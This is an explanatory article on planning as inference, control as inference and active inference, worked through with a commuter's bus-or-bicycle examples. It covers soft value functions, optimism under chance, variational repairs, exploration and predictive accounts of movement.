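# Planning as inference and sequence models that predict their own actions

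## Treating an action as something to infer

In planning as inference, an agent treats its choice of action as an unknown and infers it by computing a probability. The agent has a probability model of situations, its actions in them, and the results that follow. It supposes that the result is a good one and computes which actions probably led to it. In most theories of decision, an agent instead lists its options, estimates the result of each, and takes the best.

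Several bodies of work treat an action as something to infer. Control as inference uses probability theory to derive the algorithms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to learn to act from rewards. Active inference is a theory of brains and behaviour that began in neuroscience. Some sequence models, which are related to the networks behind chatbots, take a desired score as input and generate the actions that usually went with such a score in their data.

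All of these models assign probabilities to actions, and the probability of an action is normally a forecast of what someone will do. Depending on the model, that someone may be nobody in particular, the people whose recorded behaviour the model learned from, or the agent currently using the model. These cases are easy to confuse because their formulas can look identical.

### A commuter with two ways to work

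Suppose a commuter travels to work each morning by bus or by bicycle. Her situation at any moment is a *state*, which can be at home, at work on time, or at work late. Taking the bus and cycling are her *actions*. A *reward* is a number that scores the outcome, here 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late, and the total reward of an episode is its *return*. She arrives on time 60 per cent of the time when she takes the bus and 80 per cent when she cycles. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls such a set of probabilities a transition kernel, written P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of the next state s′ given the present state s and the action a.

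A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. (Writers on active inference often use the word for a fixed sequence of actions instead.) Suppose that the commuter's policy is to take the bus three mornings in four. The record of one morning, say "home, bus, late, reward 0", is a *trajectory*. Multiplying the chance of each action by the chance of each result gives the *joint distribution*, which covers every combination:

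| | On time | Late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Bicycle | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Longer episodes work the same way, with one factor for each event. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) writes the probability of a trajectory as p(s₁) times the product, over all time steps, of the policy p(aₜ | sₜ) and the environment's response p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

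*Conditioning* means keeping only the entries in the table that fit an observation and rescaling them to sum to one. A colleague who sees the commuter at her desk on time can discard the "late" column. The probability that she cycled is then 0.20 / 0.65, or about 0.31, up from 0.25. The original probability, 0.25, is the *prior*, and the updated probability, 0.31, is the *posterior*.

The record may omit factors that affect the outcome. The bus's 60 per cent is an average over two kinds of morning. On six mornings in ten the road is clear and the bus is punctual 90 per cent of the time; on the other four the road is jammed and the figure is 15 per cent. The state of the road is a *latent variable*, one that the model contains but nobody observes. Conditioning also updates the probability of a latent variable. If the commuter took the bus and came late, the probability of a jam rises from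 0.40 to 0.85. The colleague learns nothing about the road from her choice of the bus alone, because she chose without knowing the road's state. If she had heard the traffic report first, her choice would be evidence about the road, and the road would be a *confounder*, a hidden factor that influences both the action and the outcome.

The last tool is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one distribution p departs from another distribution q. It is the sum, over all possibilities, of p times the logarithm of p/q, and it is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the colleague's posterior (0.31 for the bicycle) departs from the prior (0.25) by only 0.008, while a resolution to cycle every day departs from the commuter's present habit by log 4, about 1.39. The measure is not symmetric. The divergence of the habit from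 the resolution is infinite, because the resolution gives probability zero to taking the bus, which the commuter does most mornings.

In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, Emanuel Todorov interprets this quantity as an expected payment. A system left alone moves between states with certain probabilities, and a controller can pay to change them. Before each step, the controller sets a price for every possible next state, then pays the price of the one that occurs. If each price is the logarithm of the ratio of the state's new probability to its old one, the expected payment is the KL divergence. In the commuter's case, giving up the bus altogether costs her 1.39, in the same units as whatever she gains by being punctual.

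### Two treatments of an action

An ordinary decision analysis of the commuter's problem would not use the 75 per cent. It would set out two distributions over results, one labelled "bus" and one labelled "bicycle", compare their expected rewards of 0.6 and 0.8, and recommend the bicycle every day. The action is a label that picks out one of the distributions, and the label has no probability of its own. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) says that in control theory and reinforcement learning generally, the controller is outside the probability model and an action is an index over a family of distributions. On this account, practitioners who speak of "conditioning on an action" are selecting a member of the family, not updating the model as they would on evidence.

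In planning as inference the action moves inside the model. It becomes a random variable with a prior of its own, and one can condition on the result and read off a posterior for the action. The colleague's calculation above, which began as detective work about a past morning, becomes a way of choosing for tomorrow: assume punctual arrival, and act on the probabilities that follow. (Where rewards come in degrees, control as inference replaces "on time" with an artificial yes-or-no variable that is likelier to be "yes" the higher the reward.)

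The two treatments do not automatically agree. Starting from her habit, the commuter who acts on the posterior will cycle 31 per cent of the time. Starting from an even prior, she will cycle 57 per cent of the time. Neither is the "always cycle" of the decision analysis, and the gap between the two figures comes entirely from the prior. One remedy is to repeat the inference. Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, describe a procedure in which the posterior over actions becomes the new policy, which then serves as the prior for another round. Each round multiplies the commuter's odds of cycling by 4/3. After ten rounds she cycles 86 per cent of the time and after twenty 99 per cent, so the best action wins in the end, whatever the habit she started with, provided that the habit gave it some chance at all.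 (In their experiments Toussaint and Storkey preferred a greedier update that jumps straight to the best action.)

Treating an action as a random variable is attractive because every technique for computing posteriors can then be used for planning. But a random variable also has statistical ties to other random variables, which can cause errors that don't arise when the action is just an index. Ortega and colleagues show that a model that samples an action and then conditions on it as though someone else had chosen it can draw false conclusions about hidden facts.

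### Where the idea came from

The idea began in engineering. Todorov, in *General duality between optimal control and estimation*, traces it to the paper in which Rudolf Kalman introduced his filter, a method for estimating a hidden state from noisy measurements. Kalman found that for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, the equations for steering a system match those for estimating its state. Todorov extended this result to non-linear and discrete systems by relating costs to probabilities through an exponential, though only for a restricted class of control problems. Computer scientists came to the idea separately. In 2003 Attias, in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, treated actions as hidden variables with their own priors and planned by computing their posterior, given that the agent reaches its goal within a set number of steps. Verma and Rao (2005), in *Graphical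 Models for Planning and Imitation in Uncertain Environments*, used one such framework for both planning and imitating another agent's goals. Toussaint and Storkey objected that Attias had to fix the number of steps in advance and that his plans did not maximise expected reward. They built a model in which maximising the probability of reward is equivalent to maximising the expected discounted return. Levine's review also credits Brian Ziebart's 2010 work on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for varied behaviour as well as for success.

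*Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) illustrates this kind of planning with a toy problem. Four blocks stand in a tower at the first of four positions on a ring, and the task is to have them in a tower at the third position after eight steps. Under the prior, each step chooses a position at random and either moves its top block one place left or right or leaves it alone. Kappen and colleagues used no separate planning procedure. They fixed the first and last arrangements as if they had observed both, then computed the probability of each move in between. Because the goal lies directly across the ring, the first block was equally likely to go left or right. By taking the most probable move at each step and breaking ties at random, the program spread the blocks out until every position held one, then stacked them again at the goal.

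The idea had reached psychology by 2012, when Botvinick and Toussaint proposed in *Planning as inference* that brains might plan by assuming that reward will come and inferring the actions that make this assumption most plausible. Their evidence was mostly suggestive. In a neural-network simulation by Solway and Botvinick, some units responded much like neurons recorded in monkeys, but Botvinick and Toussaint acknowledged that most of the work was theoretical and that researchers still had to find and test predictions that would distinguish this account from its rivals.

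### When a distribution over actions is a self-prediction

None of this settles what the prior and the posterior over actions describe. The commuter's 75 per cent describes her habit, but the blocks' fidgeting doesn't describe any planner. A *self-prediction* is a probability distribution over a system's own actions that is right or wrong depending on what the system does. If the commuter's employer believes that she takes the bus three days in four, that is not a self-prediction, because it is about somebody else. Nor is it a self-prediction if she writes down "50 per cent bus" merely to start a calculation, because she has no view on how often she will ride.

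One morning's outcome can't show that a forecast of 75 per cent was wrong, so forecasts have to be judged over many mornings. The usual method scores each forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what then happened. Her average score is lowest when her probabilities match the real frequencies, and the KL divergence of those frequencies from her forecast is the amount by which her average exceeds that minimum. If she forecasts an even split when the truth is three to one, the excess is 0.13 a day. The word "prediction" can mislead here because in reinforcement learning, as Rawat explains, it means estimating the return that a fixed policy will earn, which is a forecast of rewards rather than actions.

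Three questions distinguish the different distributions over actions. Whose behaviour makes the distribution true? Could it turn out false, or is it true by construction because the agent draws its action from it? And does the choice depend on it, so that a different distribution would have led to a different choice? As an example of truth by construction, suppose the commuter always obeys a spinner with three quarters of its face marked "bus". Her 75 per cent is accurate because the spinner determines what she does, not because she has discovered anything about herself. Many artificial agents work like this, computing a probability for each available action and then drawing one at random accordingly.

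A uniform prior gives every action the same probability. Levine assumes one for simplicity and says that the prior does not stand for the probability of an optimal action. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, make the same assumption and call the prior uninformative. The prior is not a prediction of what the agent will do, so an agent that starts from a uniform prior and ends up cycling 57 per cent of the time has not refuted it. The agent's choice still depends on the prior, as the commuter's two posteriors showed. Levine observes that one can move any uneven prior over actions into the reward function without changing the result. An uneven prior therefore works much like a preference. Three-to-one odds on the bus, for example, have the same effect as a uniform prior plus a bonus for riding it.

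A chess model trained on grandmasters' games gives the probability of every legal move in each position. These probabilities are accurate if they match how grandmasters play, which can be checked against games the model has not seen. While the model is used only to annotate other people's games, it makes no moves of its own. If it starts playing moves sampled from its distribution, the probabilities also describe its own play. If it then gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 20 per cent where grandmasters play it 5 per cent of the time, it is wrong about grandmasters but right about itself, because it samples its moves from those probabilities. If it always plays its most probable move instead, a 60 to 40 split between two moves may be accurate about grandmasters but is wrong about the model, which plays the first move every time.

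A person who says there is a 70 per cent chance that she will go running tomorrow makes a self-prediction in the full sense. Only her own conduct can confirm it, and it can easily be false, because she does not decide by a random draw that gives running a 70 per cent chance. The forecast may or may not affect her choice. If she told nobody and has forgotten it by morning, it has no effect. If she has told a friend and gets up to avoid being caught out, the forecast has helped to cause the run that makes it true. The forecast can also make the run less likely, if feeling sure of going makes her careless about setting the alarm.

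## Inferring actions from assumed success

In most tasks, rewards come in degrees and build up over many steps, so control as inference conditions on artificial yes-or-no variables instead of an event such as arriving on time. Levine adds one of these variables at every time step and assumes they are all yes. Standard probability theory then yields a policy.

### From rewards to a policy

The *optimality variable* Oₜ takes the value 1, for "yes", with probability

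p(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp(r(sₜ, aₜ)).

A reward of 0 makes "yes" certain, a reward of −1 gives it a probability of 0.37, and a reward of −10 gives it 0.00005. Rewards must be zero or negative for these to be probabilities. If rewards have an upper limit, subtracting that limit from each of them ensures this. Levine concedes that the exponential may look arbitrary at first, but it is useful because a product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum. The probability of "yes" at every step is the product of the probabilities at each step, so it equals the exponential of the episode's total reward.

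Suppose now that O is 1 at every step. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a trajectory τ is proportional to its probability under the model times the exponential of its total reward:

p(τ | every Oₜ = 1) ∝ p(s₁) × ∏ₜ p(aₜ | sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × exp(Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)).

The factor p(aₜ | sₜ) is the *action prior*, the probability the model assigns to an action before accounting for reward. If the prior is uniform and the environment is deterministic, all possible trajectories of the same length have the same prior probability, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as probable.

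An agent in the middle of an episode needs a probability for each action in its present state. Levine computes this by working backwards from the end. Let βₜ(s, a) be the probability that every step from t onwards gets a "yes", given that the agent is in state s and takes action a. At the last step this is just exp(r(s, a)). At earlier steps it is

βₜ(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) × Σ p(s′ | s, a) βₜ₊₁(s′),

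where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and βₜ(s) is the average of βₜ(s, a) over actions drawn from the prior. These quantities are the *backward messages*. Bayes' rule then gives the *posterior policy*, the probability of each action given success from here on:

p(a | s, success from t on) = p(a | s) × βₜ(s, a) / βₜ(s).

Earlier steps drop out, because the present state already contains everything about the past that matters for the future.

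Taking logarithms shows how close this is to reinforcement learning. Levine defines Q(s, a) = log βₜ(s, a) and V(s) = log βₜ(s), using the standard symbols for the values of an action and a state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a state is worth as much as its best action. Here V is the logarithm of the average of exp(Q), which is close to the best Q when the actions' Q values differ widely and close to their average when they differ little. For this reason Levine calls Q and V "soft" value functions. The posterior policy is exp(Q − V) if we leave out the uniform prior as a constant and write V as the logarithm of a sum instead of an average.

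Suppose the commuter now always cycles and has two routes. The main road is slow and has a reward of −1. The river road leads to a fork, where one turning gets her to work on time, for a reward of 0, and the other ends at a building site, for a reward of −10. Under the uniform prior, she is equally likely to take either option at each choice. Her probability of success is then (1 + 0.00005)/2, or about 0.50, on the river road and 0.37 on the main road. The posterior probability of the river road is therefore 0.50/(0.50 + 0.37), or about 0.58. Once she is at the fork, the posterior probability that she takes the good turning is 99.995 per cent.

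She takes the river road only 58 per cent of the time, even though it can give her a better result for certain. The extra unit of reward favours the river road by a factor of 2.7, but half of the coin-tossers who take it then take the wrong turn at the fork, which reduces the odds to 1.36 to 1.

### What the action prior contributes

Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Control as Hybrid Inference*, write the standard uniform prior explicitly into the model, as one divided by the number of actions. If the prior instead gives the main road 90 per cent, the posterior probability of the river road falls from 0.58 to 0.13. Keeping the uniform prior and adding a bonus of log 9, or about 2.2, for taking the main road would have the same effect, so someone who sees only how often the commuter takes each route cannot tell whether she takes the main road out of habit or because she likes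 it. *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (2026) makes the general point that comparing a posterior with its prior does not completely determine the rewards, and that inferring them requires a convention about the baseline.

### One number with two meanings

The commuter computes the soft value of the fork by averaging over what a coin-tosser would do there. But she will almost certainly take the good turning, so she seems to be planning on a false forecast of her own behaviour.

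In a deterministic environment this does no harm, because of an identity. Write R for the total reward of an episode. Then

log E[exp(R)], with actions drawn from the prior, = the maximum over policies π of { E[R] under π − KL(π ‖ prior) },

where the KL divergence compares the trajectories that π produces with those that the prior produces. The left side is the logarithm of the probability that a prior actor, someone whose actions come straight from the prior, gets a "yes" at every step. On the right is the best expected reward that any policy can reach after paying for its departure from the prior.

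The proof is short. Let Z be the prior actor's probability of success. The posterior probability of a trajectory is its prior probability times exp(R)/Z. Substituting this into the definition of the KL divergence gives, for any policy π,

E[R] under π − KL(π ‖ prior) = log Z − KL(π ‖ posterior).

The right side is largest when π is the posterior policy, which makes the last term zero and the right side equal to log Z. This is a special case of an identity from approximate inference that *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) uses throughout its analysis of planning.

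The commuter example confirms this. A commuter who chooses by tossing coins succeeds with probability 0.43, whose logarithm is −0.83. The posterior policy has an expected reward of −0.42 and a divergence from coin-tossing of 0.41, and subtracting the divergence from the reward also gives −0.83. Every other policy scores lower. Always taking the river road and the good turning earns a reward of 0, but its divergence is log 4, so it scores −1.39. Tossing coins has zero divergence but an expected reward of −3.00, so it scores −3.00.

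V is therefore both the log-probability that the prior actor would succeed and the reward this agent expects from its own future actions, minus a penalty. The agent can forecast either the prior actor's actions or its own and make the same choice now. This works only because the average is taken over exp(R). A planner that expected a coin toss at the fork and averaged the rewards themselves would value the river road at −5 and take the main road. It would be wrong about its own behavior, because at the fork it would have taken the good turning.

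With a uniform prior, the divergence from the prior is a constant minus the *entropy* of the policy, a measure of how varied its actions are. The posterior policy therefore maximises reward plus entropy, the objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. In learning algorithms, Levine explains, this amounts to subtracting from each reward the logarithm of the probability that the current policy gave to the action taken. The negative logarithm of a probability is also the standard penalty for a forecast, so the agent gets a bonus equal to the penalty that its own policy would incur as a forecast of its action. It gains by being hard to predict, up to the point where the reward it gives up outweighs the bonus. (Developers of language models use a related objective when they train a model for reward but penalise its KL divergence from an earlier version.)

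A *temperature* sets the balance between reward and variety. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) gives the one-step version of the identity, with a uniform prior, as V = (1/β) log of the average of exp(βQ). Here β is the inverse of the temperature and is unrelated to the backward messages. Lowering the temperature gives rewards more weight. If β is 10, the commuter takes the river road 99.99 per cent of the time, and as the temperature approaches zero, the probability that she takes the best action approaches 1.

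### When success depends on luck

Suppose the river road has no fork but crosses a drawbridge that is down half the time. If the bridge is down, the cyclist arrives on time and gets reward 0, and if it is up, she gets −10. She cannot find out in advance. The expected reward of the river road is −5, and the main road still earns −1, so a sensible cyclist takes the main road.

Exact inference gives the river road a probability of 0.58. Half the cyclists who take it almost surely succeed and the other half almost surely fail, so its success probability is 0.50, compared with 0.37 for the main road. The result is the same as with the fork because the calculation doesn't depend on whether a cyclist's coin toss or a drawbridge produces the even chance. A commuter who follows this posterior has an expected reward of −3.30, which is worse than the −3.00 she would get by tossing a coin to choose a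 route.

Levine traces the problem to the rule for working backwards under chance, which becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s′))].

An average of exponentials depends mostly on its largest terms, so one very good outcome can outweigh several terrible ones. Lowering the temperature helped at the fork but makes this problem worse. With rewards ten times as large, exact inference gives the gamble a probability of 99.99 per cent.

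There is no arithmetical error in this. Among many cyclists who choose routes by coin toss and then report success, 58 per cent really will have taken the river road. But their reports are also evidence about the bridge: among the successful river-road cyclists, the bridge was down 99.995 per cent of the time. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of everything that contributed to it, including events that the cyclist does not control. (A sequence model that imitates high-scoring episodes can copy lucky gambles for the same reason.)

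Levine describes the resulting agent as one that assumes it can influence its environment, with a penalty for departing from the environment's true probabilities. In the example, the penalty for making sure that the bridge is down would be log 2, or about 0.69, compared with a penalty of 1 for taking the main road. If an agent could control the bridge on those terms, it would be right to take the river road.

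The term "optimal policy" can hide the difficulty because it has two senses. *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) defines the optimal policy as the posterior policy conditioned on every optimality variable being 1, not as the policy that minimises an expected cost. In the drawbridge example, these two policies take different roads.

### Holding the environment fixed

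Levine's repair is to let success change the probabilities of the agent's actions and nothing else. He searches for the distribution over trajectories that is closest to the exact posterior, among those that keep the environment's true probabilities p(s′ | s, a). The rule for working backwards is then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)],

with an ordinary average over chance. V is still the logarithm of an average exponential over the agent's own actions. The drawbridge is now worth −5, and the probability of the river road is exp(−5)/(exp(−5) + exp(−1)), or about 0.02.

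| | Fork: probability of river road | Drawbridge: probability of river road | Drawbridge: expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tossing a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | −3.00 |
| Exact inference | 0.58 | 0.58 | −3.30 |
| Environment held fixed | 0.58 | 0.02 | −1.07 |

The repaired method correctly lets the commuter assume that she will take the good turning at the fork, but not that the drawbridge will be down. *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020) interprets the restriction as the agent's belief that it can affect the environment only through its actions.

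Statisticians call this kind of search for the best approximation within a restricted family *variational inference*. Its result is a lower bound on the log-probability of the evidence, which here is success. In the drawbridge problem, the log-probability that a coin-tosser succeeds is −0.83, while the best score for any policy that leaves the bridge's odds unchanged is −1.67. The identity therefore fails for whole episodes that involve chance. It still holds for each separate choice, because V(s) remains both the log of the average of exp(Q) under the prior and the best expected Q after subtracting the divergence.

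In control as inference, the probability of optimality is the prior actor's, and it is constant once the prior and the environment are fixed. Changing the policy can raise the lower bound on this probability but not the probability itself. Tschantz and colleagues' description of the goal as maximising the probability of optimality is therefore misleading if taken literally.

### Planning as its own type of inference

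Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues at Google DeepMind object that "planning as inference" has meant several different calculations. Some researchers, including Attias, use *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) inference, which looks for the single most probable trajectory. Levine's backward messages use *marginal* inference, which sums over all trajectories. Others use *marginal MAP*, which looks for the best fixed sequence of actions while averaging over what the environment might do. When the environment is random, none of these is equivalent to finding the best policy.

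Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues base their argument on the variational form, in which each type of inference maximises the sum of two terms. The first term measures how well the trajectories fit the environment and the rewards, and is the same for every type. The second is an entropy, which differs between types. Marginal inference includes the entropy of both the agent's actions in each state and the environment's responses. Planning inference, as they call it, omits the entropy of the actions and keeps that of the responses, and its solution is the best policy.

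The other types of inference can be ranked by the value they assign to a problem. Marginal MAP gives the closest lower bound on the true planning value. Both MAP and marginal inference with a uniform prior give values no higher than marginal MAP's. In a deterministic environment, MAP, marginal MAP and planning all give the same value, which may be why the differences attracted little attention.

Marginal MAP's weakness is that it doesn't account for the agent's ability to react to what happens. Suppose the river road ends at two bridges, exactly one of which is down each day, and the cyclist can see which when she gets there. She will always get across, so the river road is worth 0. But any plan that fixes the choice of bridge in advance fails half the time. A planner that considers only such plans assigns the river road an expected reward of −5 and takes the main road.

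To test this, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues built a task in which an agent has seven time steps to finish at a goal and can also turn a knob. At the highest setting, the agent can move anywhere, but the move that reaches the goal depends on where it is. At the lowest setting, any ordinary move reaches the goal from any other position. Finishing earns 1 with the knob at its highest setting and 0.33 at any lower setting. Their algorithm, value belief propagation, did not turn the knob and earned 1. A leading marginal MAP planner spent its first five moves turning the knob down and earned 0.33, even though it made a new plan at every step and so could have reacted. A perfect MAP planner would average about 0.13. The marginal MAP planner's mistake was to choose as if it would later be unable to respond to what it saw.

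Another experiment used 5,000 small random problems, each with four time steps and a reward only at the end, and varied how random the environment was. In the most random environments, value belief propagation chose better actions than exact versions of the other types of inference, even though it is an approximation. Exact MAP and marginal MAP did better when the environment was nearly deterministic. On six sets of tasks from a 2011 planning competition, value belief propagation roughly matched the best earlier method in the four nearly deterministic sets and beat the marginal MAP planner in the two more random ones. The experiments support the diagnosis more firmly than the algorithm, because none of the competition tasks was as random as the synthetic problems where its advantage was greatest, and it isn't guaranteed to settle on an answer.

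Planning inference alone does not remove optimism. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues value a policy by (1/λ) log E[exp(λR)], where a higher λ makes the planner more risk-seeking. At λ = 1 the drawbridge is worth −0.69, so a planner using this criterion takes it every time. At λ = 0.1 it is worth −3.80, and as λ approaches zero its value approaches the expected reward of −5. They show that Levine's repair corresponds to this limit, with a separate parameter for how much the agent values varied actions. Exact inference ties the two parameters together, which is why lowering the temperature also made the agent more risk-seeking.

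### Not knowing the environment

The drawbridge example assumed known probabilities. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) considers an agent that must learn how its environment works, and argues that exp(reward) is then the wrong probability to use. If "optimal" means "what the best policy would do", an agent that doesn't know the rewards is uncertain which actions are optimal. Its probabilities should reflect that uncertainty, which exp(reward) leaves out.

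Their main example is a chain of L states. At each state before the last, the agent can leave for a reward of zero or move right for a tiny negative reward. The final state gives a reward of either +1 or −1. The agent considers both equally likely at first, but the reward is the same in every episode, so one visit reveals it. A visit is clearly worthwhile, since the agent can collect the reward in every later episode if it is +1 and avoid the final state if it is −1.

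An agent that uses exponentiated rewards barely distinguishes leaving from moving right, so it does each half the time. It has to move right at every state to reach the end, so the expected number of episodes this takes doubles with each added state and is about half a million with 20 states. Replacing exponentiated rewards with the probability that each action is optimal does not help if the agent considers each state separately, because that probability is also one half at every state. The agent can therefore still move right for a while and then leave, even though this cannot be the best plan in either case.

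Tarbouriech and colleagues instead use the probability that the best policy would reach a given state and take a given action there. At the first state, leaving and moving right are still equally likely. But the best policy reaches the second state only if the final reward is +1, in which case it continues to the end. An agent that follows these probabilities therefore always continues to the end once it has moved right, and it needs two episodes on average to get there and learn the reward. After its random first move, the agent acts as if somebody who knew the final reward had chosen that move, even though it still considers both possible rewards equally likely.

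Computing these probabilities exactly is impractical in most problems, so Tarbouriech and colleagues developed an approximation called VAPOR, which reaches the end of the chain in the first episode. Under assumptions about the agent's initial beliefs, they prove that the total reward it loses by not knowing the best policy grows with the square root of the number of steps (apart from logarithmic factors), so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. On DeepSea, a grid task that requires long sequences of exploratory moves, VAPOR learned faster than the rival methods as the grid grew. On 57 Atari games, a simplified version for neural networks needed about half as many frames to match the peak score of a standard agent, and about two thirds as many to match that of the same agent with an entropy bonus.

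This objection is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Levine's derivation takes the rewards and the environment as given, and the chain example doesn't count against it when the environment is known. Tarbouriech and colleagues also acknowledge that algorithms based on exponentiated rewards have performed well where exploration is not the bottleneck. Their criticism applies when people use the formula to decide what an agent should try next, because the resulting probabilities do not represent what the agent has yet to learn.

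### Whose actions the model describes

The commuter's choice depends on the uniform action prior, which is a reference point rather than a claim about how people behave. An action prior fitted to real cyclists would be a forecast of their behaviour, but the formulas would stay the same.

If an agent draws its actions from the posterior policy, the policy correctly describes how the agent acts, by construction. The commuter chooses by drawing from this policy, so it does not influence her choice from outside.

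*On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference* describes the agent as inferring its actions from "the belief that the agent will observe itself being optimal". This sounds like a self-prediction, but success in this framework is a supposition. The commuter at the drawbridge can suppose that she succeeds without expecting to. With exact inference, her posterior can be right about her actions and badly wrong about the bridge, since it makes the bridge almost certain to be down whenever she takes the river road. Holding the environment fixed confines the supposition to her own actions, which she can make true. (Active inference adds a value for information to the score of an action and gives expectations about oneself a larger role.)

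A forecast of the agent's own behaviour could enter its present choice through the soft value of a later state. In standard control as inference, the identity makes it unnecessary to say whose behaviour is being forecast. An agent has a separate forecast once it has two ways of reaching a decision. Tschantz and colleagues combined a trained network, which proposes actions immediately, with a slower planner that starts from each proposal and improves it. In a simple navigation task, the proposals were vague early in training and the planner relied little on them. By the end, the planner hardly changed them, so they accurately forecast what the whole agent would do, partly because the planner started from them.

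## Acting on predictions about oneself in active inference

In control as inference, one assumes that the agent succeeds and computes what would have led to that success. In active inference, the agent's model instead gives high probability to the outcomes the agent prefers, and the agent acts to bring them about. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators developed the theory from his free energy principle, which starts from the fact that living things survive only while their sensations remain within narrow limits. A healthy person's body temperature, for example, stays close to 37°C. Friston treats such typical sensations as predictions that the creature makes about itself and then fulfils.

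### From preferences to probabilities of plans

An active inference agent has a model of its observations, the hidden states that cause them, and its own course of action. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) gives the joint distribution, leaving aside what the agent has yet to learn about its world, as

P(o, s, u) = P(u) × P(s₁) × ∏ₜ P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, u) × ∏ₜ P(oₜ | sₜ).

Here u is a fixed sequence of actions, which *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) calls a *plan*. (In some versions the agent has to infer even the part of the plan it has already carried out.) The model contains no reward. Instead, a second distribution over observations, P(o | C), gives more probability to the observations the agent prefers, and its logarithm serves as the reward.

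To perceive, the agent looks for the distribution q over hidden states that minimises the *variational free energy*,

F = E[log q(s) − log P(o, s)] = KL(q ‖ P(s | o)) − log P(o),

where the average is over states drawn from q. The last term, −log P(o), is the *surprise* of the observation. F is never lower than the surprise, and equals it when q is the exact posterior. Suppose the commuter's bus comes late, on a road that is jammed four mornings in ten. If she keeps her old opinion of the road, F is 1.45. If she raises the probability of a jam to 0.85, F falls to 0.92, which is the surprise of a late bus. No other belief about the road gives a lower figure. To reduce it further she would have to observe something else, which means acting.

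F cannot score a plan, because the plan's observations have not arrived. Active inference therefore averages over the observations the agent thinks the plan would bring. For one step, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, define the *expected free energy* in a form that comes to

G(u) = −E[log P(o | C)] − E[KL(Q(s | o, u) ‖ Q(s | u))],

where Q stands for the agent's own predictions. The first part is large when the plan would probably lead to observations the agent doesn't prefer. The second part subtracts the expected information gain, the amount by which the agent expects the observation to change its beliefs about the hidden state. Lower scores are better, and longer plans add up the scores of their steps. A *softmax* then turns scores into probabilities:

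P(u) = h(u) exp(−G(u)) / Σ h(u′) exp(−G(u′)),

where h(u) is a habit term that favours familiar plans whatever their results.

Suppose the commuter has a few spare minutes. She can stay in and drink her coffee, or walk to the bus stop, where a display shows whether the road is jammed. Her preference distribution gives 0.4 to the taste of coffee and 0.3 to each of the display's two readings. Coffee is certain and gives no information about the road, so its score is −log 0.4, or 0.92. Either reading of the display contributes −log 0.3, or 1.20, but the display also resolves her 60–40 uncertainty about the road, for an expected information gain of 0.67. Subtracting this gain gives the display a score of 0.53. If she has no habit either way, she walks to the stop with probability exp(−0.53)/(exp(−0.53) + exp(−0.92)), or about 0.60. If the display is broken and shows readings at random, the information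 gain disappears, its score rises to 1.20, and the probability drops to 0.43.

Friston and colleagues also write G as the sum of *risk*, the KL divergence of the predicted observations from the preferred ones, and *ambiguity*, the average entropy of the observations once the state is known. The working display's G of 0.53 is all risk, whereas the broken display has a risk of 0.51 and an ambiguity of 0.69. If the agent is also unsure about fixed features of its world, such as which of several rocks is valuable, the information it expects to gain about them is called *novelty* and lowers G in the same way.

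The formula measures curiosity and preference in the same units. If the commuter assigns 0.8 to coffee and 0.1 to each reading, she checks the display only 20 per cent of the time. The information is worth 0.67 to her even on a day when she plans to cycle along a canal and the state of the road makes no difference. In an ordinary decision analysis, by contrast, information is worth only as much as it improves later choices.

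The agent's model includes P(u), a prior over plans. Before it has observed the results of any plan, the agent assumes that it will probably follow one with low expected free energy. In the one-step scheme of Friston and colleagues, its final distribution over plans equals this prior. Control as inference can start from a uniform action prior that doesn't describe any agent's behavior and add goals afterwards. In active inference, by contrast, only the habit term is free of goals, and P(u) as a whole is the agent's prediction of its own behavior. This prediction is true by construction if the agent samples its plan from P(u), but not if it always takes the most probable next action, as the agents built by Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries do.

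### Movement as a prediction that comes true

Friston, Jean Daunizeau and James Kilner proposed in 2010 that the brain turns a plan, such as reaching for a cup, into muscle contractions by predicting how the movement will feel. *Predictions not commands* (Adams, Shipp and Friston, 2012) worked out what this would mean for the anatomy of the motor system, starting with the knee-jerk reflex. A tap on the tendon stretches the thigh muscle, receptors in the muscle signal the stretch to the spinal cord, and motor neurons there contract the muscle until the receptors' signals return to normal.

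The same circuit can produce a voluntary movement when the brain sends the spinal cord a prediction of the signals that the arm's receptors would produce during a reach. The spinal cord compares this prediction with the actual signals from the motionless arm. The mismatch, or *prediction error*, activates the motor neurons, and the arm moves until the error is gone.

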